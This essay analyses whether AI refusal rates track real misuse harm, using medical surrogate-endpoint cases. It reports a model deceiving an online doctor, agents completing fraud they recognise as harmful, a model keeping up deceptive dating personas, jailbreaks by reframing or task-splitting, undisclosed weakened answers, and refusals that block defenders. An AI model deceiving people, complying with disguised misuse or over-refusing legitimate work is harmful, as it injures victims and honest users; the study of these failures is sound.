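Refusals also leave harm unchanged when the model complies with the requests that lead to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, studied this with phone-use agents, models that read a phone's screen and operate its apps by tapping and typing. The title refers to a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history to get a prescription from an online doctor.

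The researchers collected 144 examples of misuse from officially disclosed cases, each breaking a specific law or regulation. They expanded these into 1,381 plain-language instructions for 27 commercial apps, without jailbreaks. In the simplest test, the agent saw the phone's home screen and an instruction, and the researchers recorded whether it refused at that first step. They also ran five agents through 50 complete tasks on a real phone. A person approved every action and blocked the last harmful one, such as sending a message, so a "completed" task is one the agent would have finished without the block.

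| Model | First step: all refused | First step: harassment refused | First step: fraud refused | Real phone: refused | Real phone: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 37.9% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

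Gemini and ByteDance's Seed refused few instructions. Most of their refusals were for harassment and abuse, where the instruction itself contains an insult or a threat, and they almost never refused fraud. GPT-5.4 is a clear exception, so the pattern isn't inevitable. The last two models, which anyone can download, never refused.

Sun and colleagues attribute the low fraud figures to how ordinary the tasks look. Many scams consist of sending a message, posting a phone number or directing someone to another app, which honest people also do every day. Because the tasks are ordinary, they are also easy for the agents. When the researchers compared agents' actions step by step with a recorded correct sequence, Gemini completed 52% of the fraud tasks and 39.6% of all tasks. In other cases, no single action is harmful. Reporting a post is a normal use of an app, so a test that scores one request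 at a time will miss the abuse when an agent files hundreds of reports against a competitor.

A model's refusal rate could therefore rise a great deal without the model refusing any more fraud tasks. Harassment makes up 38.1% of the original 144 examples. If the longer list has the same mix and Google trained Gemini to refuse every harassment task, Gemini's overall refusal rate would rise from 4.4% to about 40%, while its refusal rate for fraud would still be 1.4%.

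The explanation is incomplete because agents often carry out tasks they can recognize as harmful. GUI-Owl identified 68.8% of the instructions as harmful when the researchers asked about them, but it refused none when given the same instructions as tasks. A benchmark that tests a model in conversation could therefore overestimate how often the same model refuses when operating a phone.

The study is a limited measure of harm. A "completed" fraud task means a scam message was ready to send, not that anyone lost money. The regulations also define misuse broadly enough to include posts that discourage marriage or flaunt wealth, which many people wouldn't want a model to refuse. And the models are no longer the newest. But the fraud problem also appears in real use.

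In April 2026, Anthropic found that a company in China was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few cases Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but it continued. Testing Claude on prompts that openly ask for help with a romance scam would not have detected this misuse.

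Harmful work can also be split into parts that each look innocuous. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests from one developer of surveillance tools, but it refused less consistently when the work was split up.

### Help that was available anyway

Some refusals prevent little harm because the user can easily get the same help elsewhere. If a search engine returns the same instructions, *d* is close to zero, and so is the harm a refusal can prevent. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models made no clear difference to how many beginners finished the core tasks. This result is consistent with the argument, but the trial was too small to prove it.

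Sometimes the model does help, but something else limits the harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, and most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. Refusing to write them would have prevented very little persuasion. The influence operations with the widest genuine audiences worked through state media, which already had radio stations, television channels and professional editors. They got their audience, which was the scarce resource, from those outlets rather than from Claude.

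The argument is much weaker when a model does the work instead of explaining it, because a search engine can provide only the explanation. According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique, but they needed less labor than before. One French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organizations and the software companies that serve them, tracking 42 targets and getting inside at least 14. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would previously have taken a team.

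In the phone study, the researchers needed an average of 78 seconds to do each of the 50 tasks by hand, so a refusal barely slows a misuser who wants to post one fake review. GUI-Owl took 58 seconds per task. At that speed, one phone running for 24 hours could attempt nearly 1,500 tasks, while a person working for eight hours could do about 370. Refusing to automate misuse can therefore prevent harm even if anyone could do each step unaided. But GUI-Owl runs on a single consumer graphics card and never refuses, so displacement remains a problem.

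### Delay and effort

Going elsewhere takes time, money and some skill, and people who are refused may lose interest, run out of money or make a mistake that gets them caught. On this view, a refusal that people can get around still works if it makes misuse troublesome enough that some of them stop or settle for worse help.

The best case for this in Anthropic's report is a researcher who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models. The company estimates that the help was mostly clerical and worth substantially less than what its stronger models would have provided. In terms of the formula, the researcher got help elsewhere, but *d*′ was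 well below *d*. But the estimate is Anthropic's judgment of its own safeguards, and the company couldn't have seen whether the researcher was also using a competitor's model.

The effort people make to reach Claude is indirect evidence that the alternatives are worse. Users in the report hid their locations, rented access from resellers, opened accounts under false names and stole other customers' access keys. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. If free models that never refuse were just as useful, most of this effort would be pointless. Claude's quality doesn't explain all of it, though, because stolen keys also let criminals run attacks at someone else's expense and under someone else's name.

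Other cases suggest that extra effort does little to deter determined people. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of being banned. When Claude refused to write a report for a Chinese surveillance operation, the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In the Central African Republic, an operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have spared someone, but the operator continued the propaganda by attributing the claims to anonymous sources.

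Anthropic had these cases to report partly because all of these people persisted. Someone who gave up after one refusal wouldn't appear in a collection of disrupted operations, so the report is bound to make refusals look like less of a deterrent than they are. Researchers can model effort as a deterrent, but they would still need to know how many people give up, which these cases don't show.

The extra effort that refusals impose probably matters most for misuse that is barely profitable. Anthropic argues that cheap AI labor makes it worthwhile to attack targets that criminals would once have ignored. If so, refusals that raise the cost of that labor should make some of those targets unprofitable again, even though every criminal could still get around them. The effect would be smallest for someone with a strong motive and only one target, such as a person planning a biological attack, because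 a few extra weeks of work may not deter them.

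## Refusals that cause harm of their own

A surrogate can also improve while the true endpoint gets worse. This is called the surrogate paradox. Such a surrogate is more dangerous than one that predicts nothing, because people use the harmful treatment more widely when they see good results. The best-known example comes from a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

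After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start too early in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, often because the ventricles go into a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood. An extra beat can trigger this rhythm, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. Doctors often treated the beats with drugs, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. They did so without verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden death, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

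The trial, known as CAST, tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine, which slow the heart's electrical signal by blocking the channels that let sodium into its cells. The FDA had approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. By then, safety data had linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

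Enrollment began in June 1987 at 27 centers, with a target of 4,400 patients. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Every patient first took the drugs in an open-label phase. Only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, 1,727 according to Veeva's record of the trial, went on to the randomized comparison with placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved in everyone who entered the comparison, so a failure to suppress the beats couldn't explain a bad result.

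In April 1989, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because more patients were dying on them. The final results for those two drugs cover an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

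NEJM Journal Watch calls the difference in total deaths highly significant. About one extra patient died for every 21 treated, and most of these deaths were of the kind doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent.

The researchers continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, and changed the entry rules to enroll patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The researchers stopped this trial early too, because a longer one was unlikely to show a benefit.

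The excess deaths were probably related to the damage that a heart attack leaves behind. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slowed electrical signal can circle back and restart itself, producing the dangerous rhythm that the drugs were supposed to prevent. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths to this damage. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply were about equally common in both groups, but were more often fatal in patients taking the drugs.

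Evidence that a treatment does harm can be applied too broadly, as can evidence that it works. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the FDA added its most prominent type of warning to flecainide's label, and doctors used this class of drugs much less for decades, turning to another class with its own side effects. Another review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, considers the warning justified for patients like those in CAST, but argues that doctors then avoided the drug in people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had never studied.

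### Torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and voxelotor

The drug torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol that tends to be higher in people who have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer tested it in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib, which raised HDL by about 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by about 25%. Both surrogates improved, but 93 people on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 on a statin alone. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 and never sold the drug.

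The harm is well established, because the trial was large and randomized and the hazard ratio for death was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The cause is less certain, because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about 5 points and increased a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and later drugs of the same type without those effects didn't increase deaths. Those later drugs still didn't show that HDL was a reliable surrogate. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) note in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* that artificially raising HDL has not consistently reduced heart attacks and strokes.

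The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. The RECORD trial later followed 4,447 patients for about six years. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) reports, based on RECORD and pooled analyses of other trials, that adding the drug to standard treatment didn't reduce cardiovascular risk, led to more hospital admissions for heart failure, and may have caused more heart attacks.

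There is strong evidence that rosiglitazone causes heart failure, and the mechanism is understood. The drug makes the body retain fluid, which a weak heart struggles to pump. The evidence that it causes heart attacks is disputed. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010, while the FDA restricted it, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a reanalysis of the RECORD trial. RECORD didn't find more deaths overall, so rosiglitazone is a weaker example than the CAST drugs.

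Voxelotor, a drug for sickle cell disease, is the most recent case. In this disease, abnormal hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, deforms red blood cells and destroys many of them. The FDA gave voxelotor accelerated approval in 2019 because it raised hemoglobin levels. Pfizer withdrew it worldwide in September 2024, citing more painful crises and deaths. In a trial of 236 children at high risk of stroke, eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo.

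This harm is the least certain of the four. If the drug made no difference, two groups of equal size would split ten deaths at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time, and infections such as malaria may explain some of the deaths. The harm is still plausible because voxelotor makes hemoglobin hold oxygen more tightly. This keeps the red cells intact but may also make them release less oxygen to the tissues, so a patient's hemoglobin could rise without any increase in usable oxygen.

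These drugs are famous because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often surrogates mislead this badly. Exaggerated treatment effects may be a more common problem. Ciani and colleagues cite an analysis in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported treatment effects more than 40% larger than trials that measured outcomes such as survival.

### Routes that bypass the surrogate

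In all four cases, the drug appears to have affected patients by a route that bypassed the surrogate. We can write this as

total effect = effect through the surrogate + effect by other routes.

Torcetrapib may have helped slightly through its effect on cholesterol, but the drug did more harm by other routes. No cholesterol measurement, however precise, can detect that harm.

For refusals, the effect through the surrogate is the harm that developers prevent by denying help to misusers. There are at least two other routes. A refusal can also deny help to someone trying to prevent harm, and it can drive a misuser to a service where nobody is watching. The change in harm is then

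Δ*H* = −*B* + *D* + *L*,

where *B* is the harm prevented by refusing misusers, *D* is the harm that refused defenders would otherwise have prevented, and *L* is the harm the developer would have stopped if it had kept sight of the user. A refusal rate says nothing about the size of *D* or *L*. Refusals do net harm only if *D* + *L* is larger than *B*.

### Refusing defenders

The most prominent case occurred during a hantavirus outbreak. According to a Digital Trends summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, also describes Claude as having blocked the researchers, but relies on the same investigation and so is not independent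 confirmation. In the forum thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user gives an anecdotal account of Claude answering questions about the virus but flagging the chat when they turned to developing a vaccine.

The CDC case is evidence that refusals affect people doing important protective work. It doesn't establish that the outbreak lasted longer or that anyone became sicker. If someone had, that harm would count against the refusals, but it wouldn't be misuse harm, because the virus was natural. The refusals could have increased misuse harm only if the people refused had been protecting others against misusers.

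Cybersecurity fits that description much better, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that developers weigh both uses before deciding what a model should refuse. The paper, mostly by researchers at the AI security company Irregular, appeared in February 2026. It rates each request on five scales:

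- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much damage the attack could do
- how much expertise the work requires
- how much the answer could improve someone's defenses
- how often legitimate users make such requests

The ratings don't depend on what users say about their intentions, since attackers can lie. In one test, three leading models refused a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and erase the activity logs, but complied when the same instructions had a different introduction. Models that decide based on the introduction can frustrate an honest person who explains the task badly and help an attacker who has a good cover story.

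Linder and colleagues rate a request to scan a private program for common security flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack, and defenders often make such requests. If the user also wants the model to write code that exploits any flaws, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the model must then find vulnerable targets online and run the code against them, it is carrying out nearly the whole attack. Refusing every request that mentions security flaws would produce a higher refusal rate than refusing only the last kind of request, but it would also leave more flaws for attackers to find.

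The framework helps developers think about *D* but doesn't measure it. The ratings are expert judgments, and the experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much skill one common method of stealing passwords requires. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings can miss attacks split across several requests. The framework also leaves out how often attackers make each request, which is needed to work out the net effect.

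Refusals can cause more harm than they prevent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new filter refuses 10,000 cybersecurity requests a year, 100 from attackers and 9,900 from defenders. Answering an attacker raises the chance of a $1 million break-in by one percentage point, which adds $10,000 of expected harm. Answering a defender lowers the chance of a similar break-in by 0.02 points, which prevents $200 of expected harm. If nobody can get help elsewhere, the filter prevents $1 million of expected harm by refusing attackers but causes $1.98 million by refusing defenders. It would do more good than harm only if attackers made more than about 2% of the requests.

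Displacement can change the answer in either direction.

| Attackers who find equal help elsewhere | Defenders who do | Harm prevented | Protection lost | Net change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,980,000 | +$980,000 |
| 20% | 80% | $800,000 | $396,000 | −$404,000 |
| 80% | 20% | $200,000 | $1,584,000 | +$1,384,000 |

The last row describes a worrying possibility, because attackers may find it easier than honest users do to get around a refusal. A hospital or government agency may let its staff use only approved software, and honest users have little reason to learn jailbreaks. Digital Trends reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the discussion.

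However, the most dangerous help may be worth far more to an attacker than $10,000. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, while the benefits to defenders are spread over many people. An average could therefore make refusals look harmful in a year without a major attack, even if their main value is preventing one.

Developers already take the harm to defenders seriously. OpenAI executives have been reluctant to let models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers, according to Digital Trends. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, warns that overly strict rules could slow biomedical innovation and overly weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse. It also thinks AI could shorten the time between the first sign of an outbreak and a coordinated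 response, and refusals could obstruct that kind of work.

A developer can reduce *D* by giving vetted users a version with looser filters. Anthropic argues in its September 2026 misuse report that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. A filter can't reliably detect a user's intent in highly technical work, so it can't permit all the beneficial uses while blocking all the harmful ones. Vetting would help a CDC laboratory that had already obtained access, but it would do less for a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software. It also makes the refusal rate harder to interpret, because the public model can refuse almost everything in a subject while the most important defenders use another version.

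### Losing sight of a misuser

The other argument is that a refusal can deprive a developer of information. If a misuser keeps using the developer's model, the developer may notice a pattern, close the account and warn others. If a refusal leads that person to switch to a model running on a private computer, nobody can do any of this.

Developers learn from misuse they can see. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its filters for the highest-risk users. Some users have left after refusals, as when the relay platform's developers sent customers' biology prompts to more permissive models.

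But refused users don't always leave. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests from a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group stayed, hid its purpose and divided the work among separate sessions. Anthropic eventually found the group and banned its accounts, but by then it had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that worked without Claude. The bird flu researcher also stayed, so the safeguards limited the help while Anthropic could still observe the user.

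A refusal can even start an investigation. Anthropic looked more closely at the relay platform after its filter blocked the chikungunya request, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. If the filter had let the request through without flagging it, the company might not have noticed. Answering requests doesn't guarantee that a company can see how its model is used. The platform used a service under which Anthropic retains no customer data, and its users kept reaching Claude through it after the ban.

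The argument also assumes that a developer will act on what it sees. The Decoder, again citing the Wall Street Journal's investigation, reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons but did not tell any authorities. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* notes that no US law requires companies to disclose such questions. Suspending an account without telling anyone may also send the user elsewhere, so some of the loss of detection may come from bans instead of refusals. Anthropic, by contrast, says it shared its findings on the relay platform with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. Those companies may still detect a misuser who moves to them.

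Even where a developer watches closely and reports what it finds, the benefit has to outweigh the help it gives by answering. Let *p*₀ again be the chance that an attempt succeeds unaided, *d* what the model's help adds, *d*′ what help from elsewhere adds, and *k* the share of attempts the developer stops if the user stays. An answered attempt then succeeds with probability

(1 − *k*) × (*p*₀ + *d*),

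and the attempt of someone who leaves after a refusal succeeds with probability *p*₀ + *d*′. Refusing that person increases harm only if

*k* > (*d* − *d*′) / (*p*₀ + *d*).

Suppose that an attempt at misuse succeeds 2% of the time without help (*p*₀), 4% with the model's help and 3% with the help available elsewhere. When a refused user leaves for that other help, the refusal increases expected harm only if the developer would have stopped more than a quarter of the attempts the model helped. If the developer stopped 30% of attempts by users who stayed, those the model helped would succeed 2.8% of the time and those it refused to help would succeed 1.4% of the time, while attempts by users who left would succeed 3% of the time. Refusing would then increase total harm only if more than about 88% of refused users left, or about 54% if the help elsewhere were as good as the model's.

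The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument holds only if there are good alternatives, detection is effective and the rate of departure is high. Good alternatives and a high rate of departure are most plausible for ordinary fraud or hacking. For biological weapons, a developer that knowingly provides dangerous instructions so that it can keep watching takes an enormous risk, because a single missed case could kill many people.

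A developer might also try to limit a model's help without telling users. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Fortune (2026) reported that the model showed users a notice when it redirected a biology or cybersecurity request, but that a separate restriction weakened its answers on AI research without any notice. Critics objected that users expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't. Hidden limits might let the developer observe misusers for longer, but a defender who received a weakened answer wouldn't know to look for a better one. Hiding the limits could therefore make *L* smaller and *D* larger.

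### What would show net harm

No published study appears to have shown that a higher refusal rate increases misuse harm overall. Models do refuse some defenders, and some misusers do move elsewhere, but the evidence doesn't show that the resulting harm exceeds the harm refusals prevent. CAST could test whether heart drugs caused more deaths than they prevented because it compared deaths in two randomized groups.

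For cybersecurity, a developer could introduce a stricter filter to a randomly chosen half of its business customers first, then compare the number of break-ins in each half over the following months. That would measure the protection customers lost, which would need to be weighed against the attacks the stricter filter prevented elsewhere. To estimate the harm from lost detection, investigators would have to trace what refused users did next, including through other companies' models, and compare them with similar users whom the model had answered. A rise in total misuse harm after refusals increased, whichever model the misusers had used, would be evidence of net harm. A developer that counted only misuse of its own model could record a fall while the total rose, because its figures would omit the harm to unprotected defenders and the crimes of users who had left.

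## Where refusal rate is a good stand-in, and where that stops

For some kinds of misuse, so few steps separate the model's answer from the harm that a higher refusal rate is fairly good evidence of less harm. However, no large trials have recorded refusal rates and harm together, as they have for some surrogate endpoints in medicine. Because of such trials, doctors can use a blood test to judge whether HIV drugs are working, and regulators can approve new blood pressure drugs without waiting to count strokes.

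### HIV viral load and blood pressure

Viral load is the number of copies of HIV's genetic material per milliliter of a patient's blood. It was a promising surrogate from the start because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. In a study of about 1,600 American men, fewer than 1% of those who began with 500 copies or fewer died of AIDS within six years, compared with about 70% of those who began with more than 30,000.

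That is only an individual-level association, and CD4 count, an older surrogate, had one too. HIV destroys CD4 immune cells, and patients with fewer of them get sick sooner. The Concorde trial assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to take zidovudine either immediately or later, usually once they became ill. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, but 92% of that group survived three years, compared with 94% of the group that waited.

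Viral load was a better surrogate when researchers compared treatments. In a 1997 trial with 1,156 patients, adding a third drug to two others suppressed the virus in far more people, and 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% on two drugs. The FDA found across several trials that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load went with less illness, and it began to grant full approval based on viral load. The surrogate was imperfect, since a pooled analysis of trials of one older class of drugs found that two treatments could lower viral load equally and still differ in how many patients became ill. But the trials and national statistics both fit the mechanism. US deaths from AIDS nearly halved between 1996 and 1997 as the new combinations came into use.

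There is more evidence for blood pressure. By 2016 researchers could pool 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants. Each 10-point fall in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, went with about 27% fewer strokes and 13% fewer deaths. The variety of drugs matters as much as the number of patients. Some make the kidneys remove salt, some relax the arteries and others slow the heart. Since several unrelated classes of drugs prevent strokes, the benefit most likely comes from the fall in pressure rather than from some other property of one class.

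Even so, specialists trust blood pressure only moderately as a surrogate. In *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*, Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues (2014) surveyed 74 people from regulators, drug companies and universities about four markers. Blood pressure scored 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy as a surrogate for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and the other three scored below 3. Asked about a hypothetical drug that lowered blood pressure and met every other requirement, 41 respondents would have approved it and 18 wanted a trial measuring real outcomes first.

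### Doxazosin

Doxazosin was a precedent for the 18. It relaxes blood vessels, and doctors had prescribed it for high blood pressure for years before the ALLHAT trial compared it with chlorthalidone, an old and cheap diuretic. About 9,000 patients took doxazosin and 15,000 took chlorthalidone. All were at least 55 and had high blood pressure and another risk factor for heart disease.

Doxazosin and chlorthalidone both lowered blood pressure, and the two groups' average systolic readings were within about 3 points of each other. Heart attacks and deaths were about equally common in both groups, as expected from those readings. But after four years, about 8.1% of the doxazosin group had developed heart failure, compared with 4.5% of the chlorthalidone group, and strokes were 19% more common in the doxazosin group. The researchers stopped the doxazosin part of the trial early, in 2000. They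 estimated that the small difference in blood pressure could explain only a minor part of the extra heart failure.

ALLHAT had no placebo group, so doxazosin may have caused heart failure, or it may only have prevented less of it than a diuretic, which removes the excess fluid that a failing heart lets build up. Either way, a doctor choosing between the drugs by blood pressure would have expected little difference. Weir and Taylor describe a formal requirement called causal necessity, under which a treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it also affects the surrogate. Blood pressure fails that requirement for heart failure, even though it predicts strokes well across most drugs.

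The patients matter as well as the drug. Schievink and colleagues cite aliskiren, which in one trial lowered blood pressure in people with diabetes and kidney disease but appeared to raise their risk of stroke. The final excess of strokes could have been due to chance, so aliskiren is weaker evidence than doxazosin. It still shows why a regulator wouldn't assume that a drug added to other treatments in very sick patients will do what similar drugs did in healthier ones.

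A surrogate can therefore be trusted only for particular treatments, patients and outcomes. For refusal rate, the outcome matters most, because types of misuse differ widely in what has to happen between the model's answer and the harm.

| Misuse | What still has to happen after the model answers |
|---|---|
| Sexual image of a real person | Nothing, although sharing the image makes the harm worse |
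| Scam message | It reaches someone who believes it and pays |
| Attack code | It works against a real target and gets past the defenses |
| Biological weapon | Someone obtains materials, does weeks or months of laboratory work and releases the result |

### When the output is the harm

A sexual image of a real person, made without their consent, is the clearest case. In the formula for the harm a model adds, *N* × *q* × *d* × *S*, the term *d* is how much the model's help adds to the chance of success. For someone who couldn't make the image any other way, getting it from the model is success, so *d* is close to 1. Each refusal then removes one harmful item, unless the user turns elsewhere. If *w* is the share of refused users who do that and succeed, the number of harmful images is

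*N* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *w*].

Suppose people make 1,000 such requests, and a safeguard change cuts the share that the model fulfills from 50% to 5%.

| Refused users who get the image elsewhere | Images before | Images after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 600 | 240 | 60% |
| 80% | 900 | 810 | 10% |

In the top row, the fall in harmful answers equals the fall in harm, so the refusal rate would be a nearly ideal surrogate. It keeps some of that value in the second row. A count of images doesn't measure harm exactly, since one picture sent to a victim's classmates may hurt more than ten that nobody sees. But the count resembles what Weir and Taylor call an intermediate endpoint, such as how often a patient has chest pain, because reducing it is worthwhile even if nothing else improves.

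### The Grok images

The largest real example involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok has a public account on the social network X, where it answers users and posts the images they ask for. In late December 2025, users began asking it in huge numbers to undress people, including children, in photographs.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers 11 days and puts the share at 65%, or about 3 million, using a broader definition that includes men, children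 and anyone in swimwear. In its random sample of 20,000 images, 101 appeared to be sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 in total, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The researchers didn't see the prompts, so they couldn't tell how many of the adults had consented.

X restricted image generation to paying subscribers around January 9. About five days later, it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues report that the first step significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no later total. The best before-and-after comparison comes from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which found that 53% of sampled images showed people in minimal clothing between December 25 and January 1, compared with fewer than 10% on January 13 and 14.

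A fall that large within two weeks is very unlikely to be chance, and is good evidence that X could quickly change what the public account produced. But it doesn't establish how many fewer sexualized images there were. Grok was posting about 35,000 images a day before the surge and about 490,000 a day during it. If 53% of the images before the surge were sexualized, the account was posting about 18,000 sexualized images a day. If it was still posting 200,000 images a day in mid-January and 10% were sexualized, there were 20,000. The daily number would then have been slightly higher than before the surge, even though the share had fallen by four fifths.

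The comparison also cannot show that refusals caused the fall. Some of it probably came from the model's behavior. *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reports that researchers saw the account fulfill fewer image requests even from subscribers, sometimes describing a scene or producing a tamer version instead. But the paywall had also changed who was asking, and verified users went from making 22% of the images to making virtually all of them. A paywall can prevent harmful images without changing the refusal rate, so refusals fail the test of causal necessity here, as blood pressure did with doxazosin. In the same two weeks, Musk warned users that they would face consequences for illegal images, several governments opened investigations, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and some users may have lost interest. Without a similar group of users who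 kept the old version, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed to the fall.

The figures also leave out images made elsewhere. The nearest alternative was Grok's separate app and website, which still produced sexual images that anyone judging the safeguards by the public account would have missed. AI Forensics found that these were far more explicit than the ones on X. In January, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. According to Dagens' *Despite controversies and restrictions, Grok still generates nonconsensual sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The refusal rate rose from 18% to 33%, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance, and Reuters couldn't say what caused it.

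It is harder to judge how much other services could make up the difference. Nolan (2026) reports an estimate of about 6,700 sexualized images an hour from Grok, against an average of 79 at the five other leading sites. That suggests most of Grok's users had not been using those sites, perhaps because Grok was free, easy to use and already part of an app they had open. Many of them may never have looked for a replacement, though more committed users probably would have. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that a major site for such material shut down in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it, but that earlier research on cutting off harmful sites' income found limited deterrent effects.

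The value of one company's refusals also depends on what its competitors do. In the Reuters tests, chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta consistently declined similar prompts, so a user refused by Grok had fewer alternatives. Laws can reduce *w* further. By October 2026 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users of the standalone Grok from generating pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, as Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. If such rules work, each company's refusal rate becomes a better surrogate for this harm, even if the company changes nothing.

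### One input to a long project

In biology, the link between refusal rate and harm is much weaker because the model's answer is one input among many. Models do help with the early written work. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with models as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). But in Active Site's trial, where beginners also had to do the laboratory work, models made no clear difference to how many finished. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they don't measure how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory, but a refusal can only remove the benefit that would have remained.

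Refusals are arguably more powerful against long projects. Suppose a project needs ten pieces of help and the model gives each one half the time. If the refusals are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. A refusal rate of only 50% would then stop nearly everyone.

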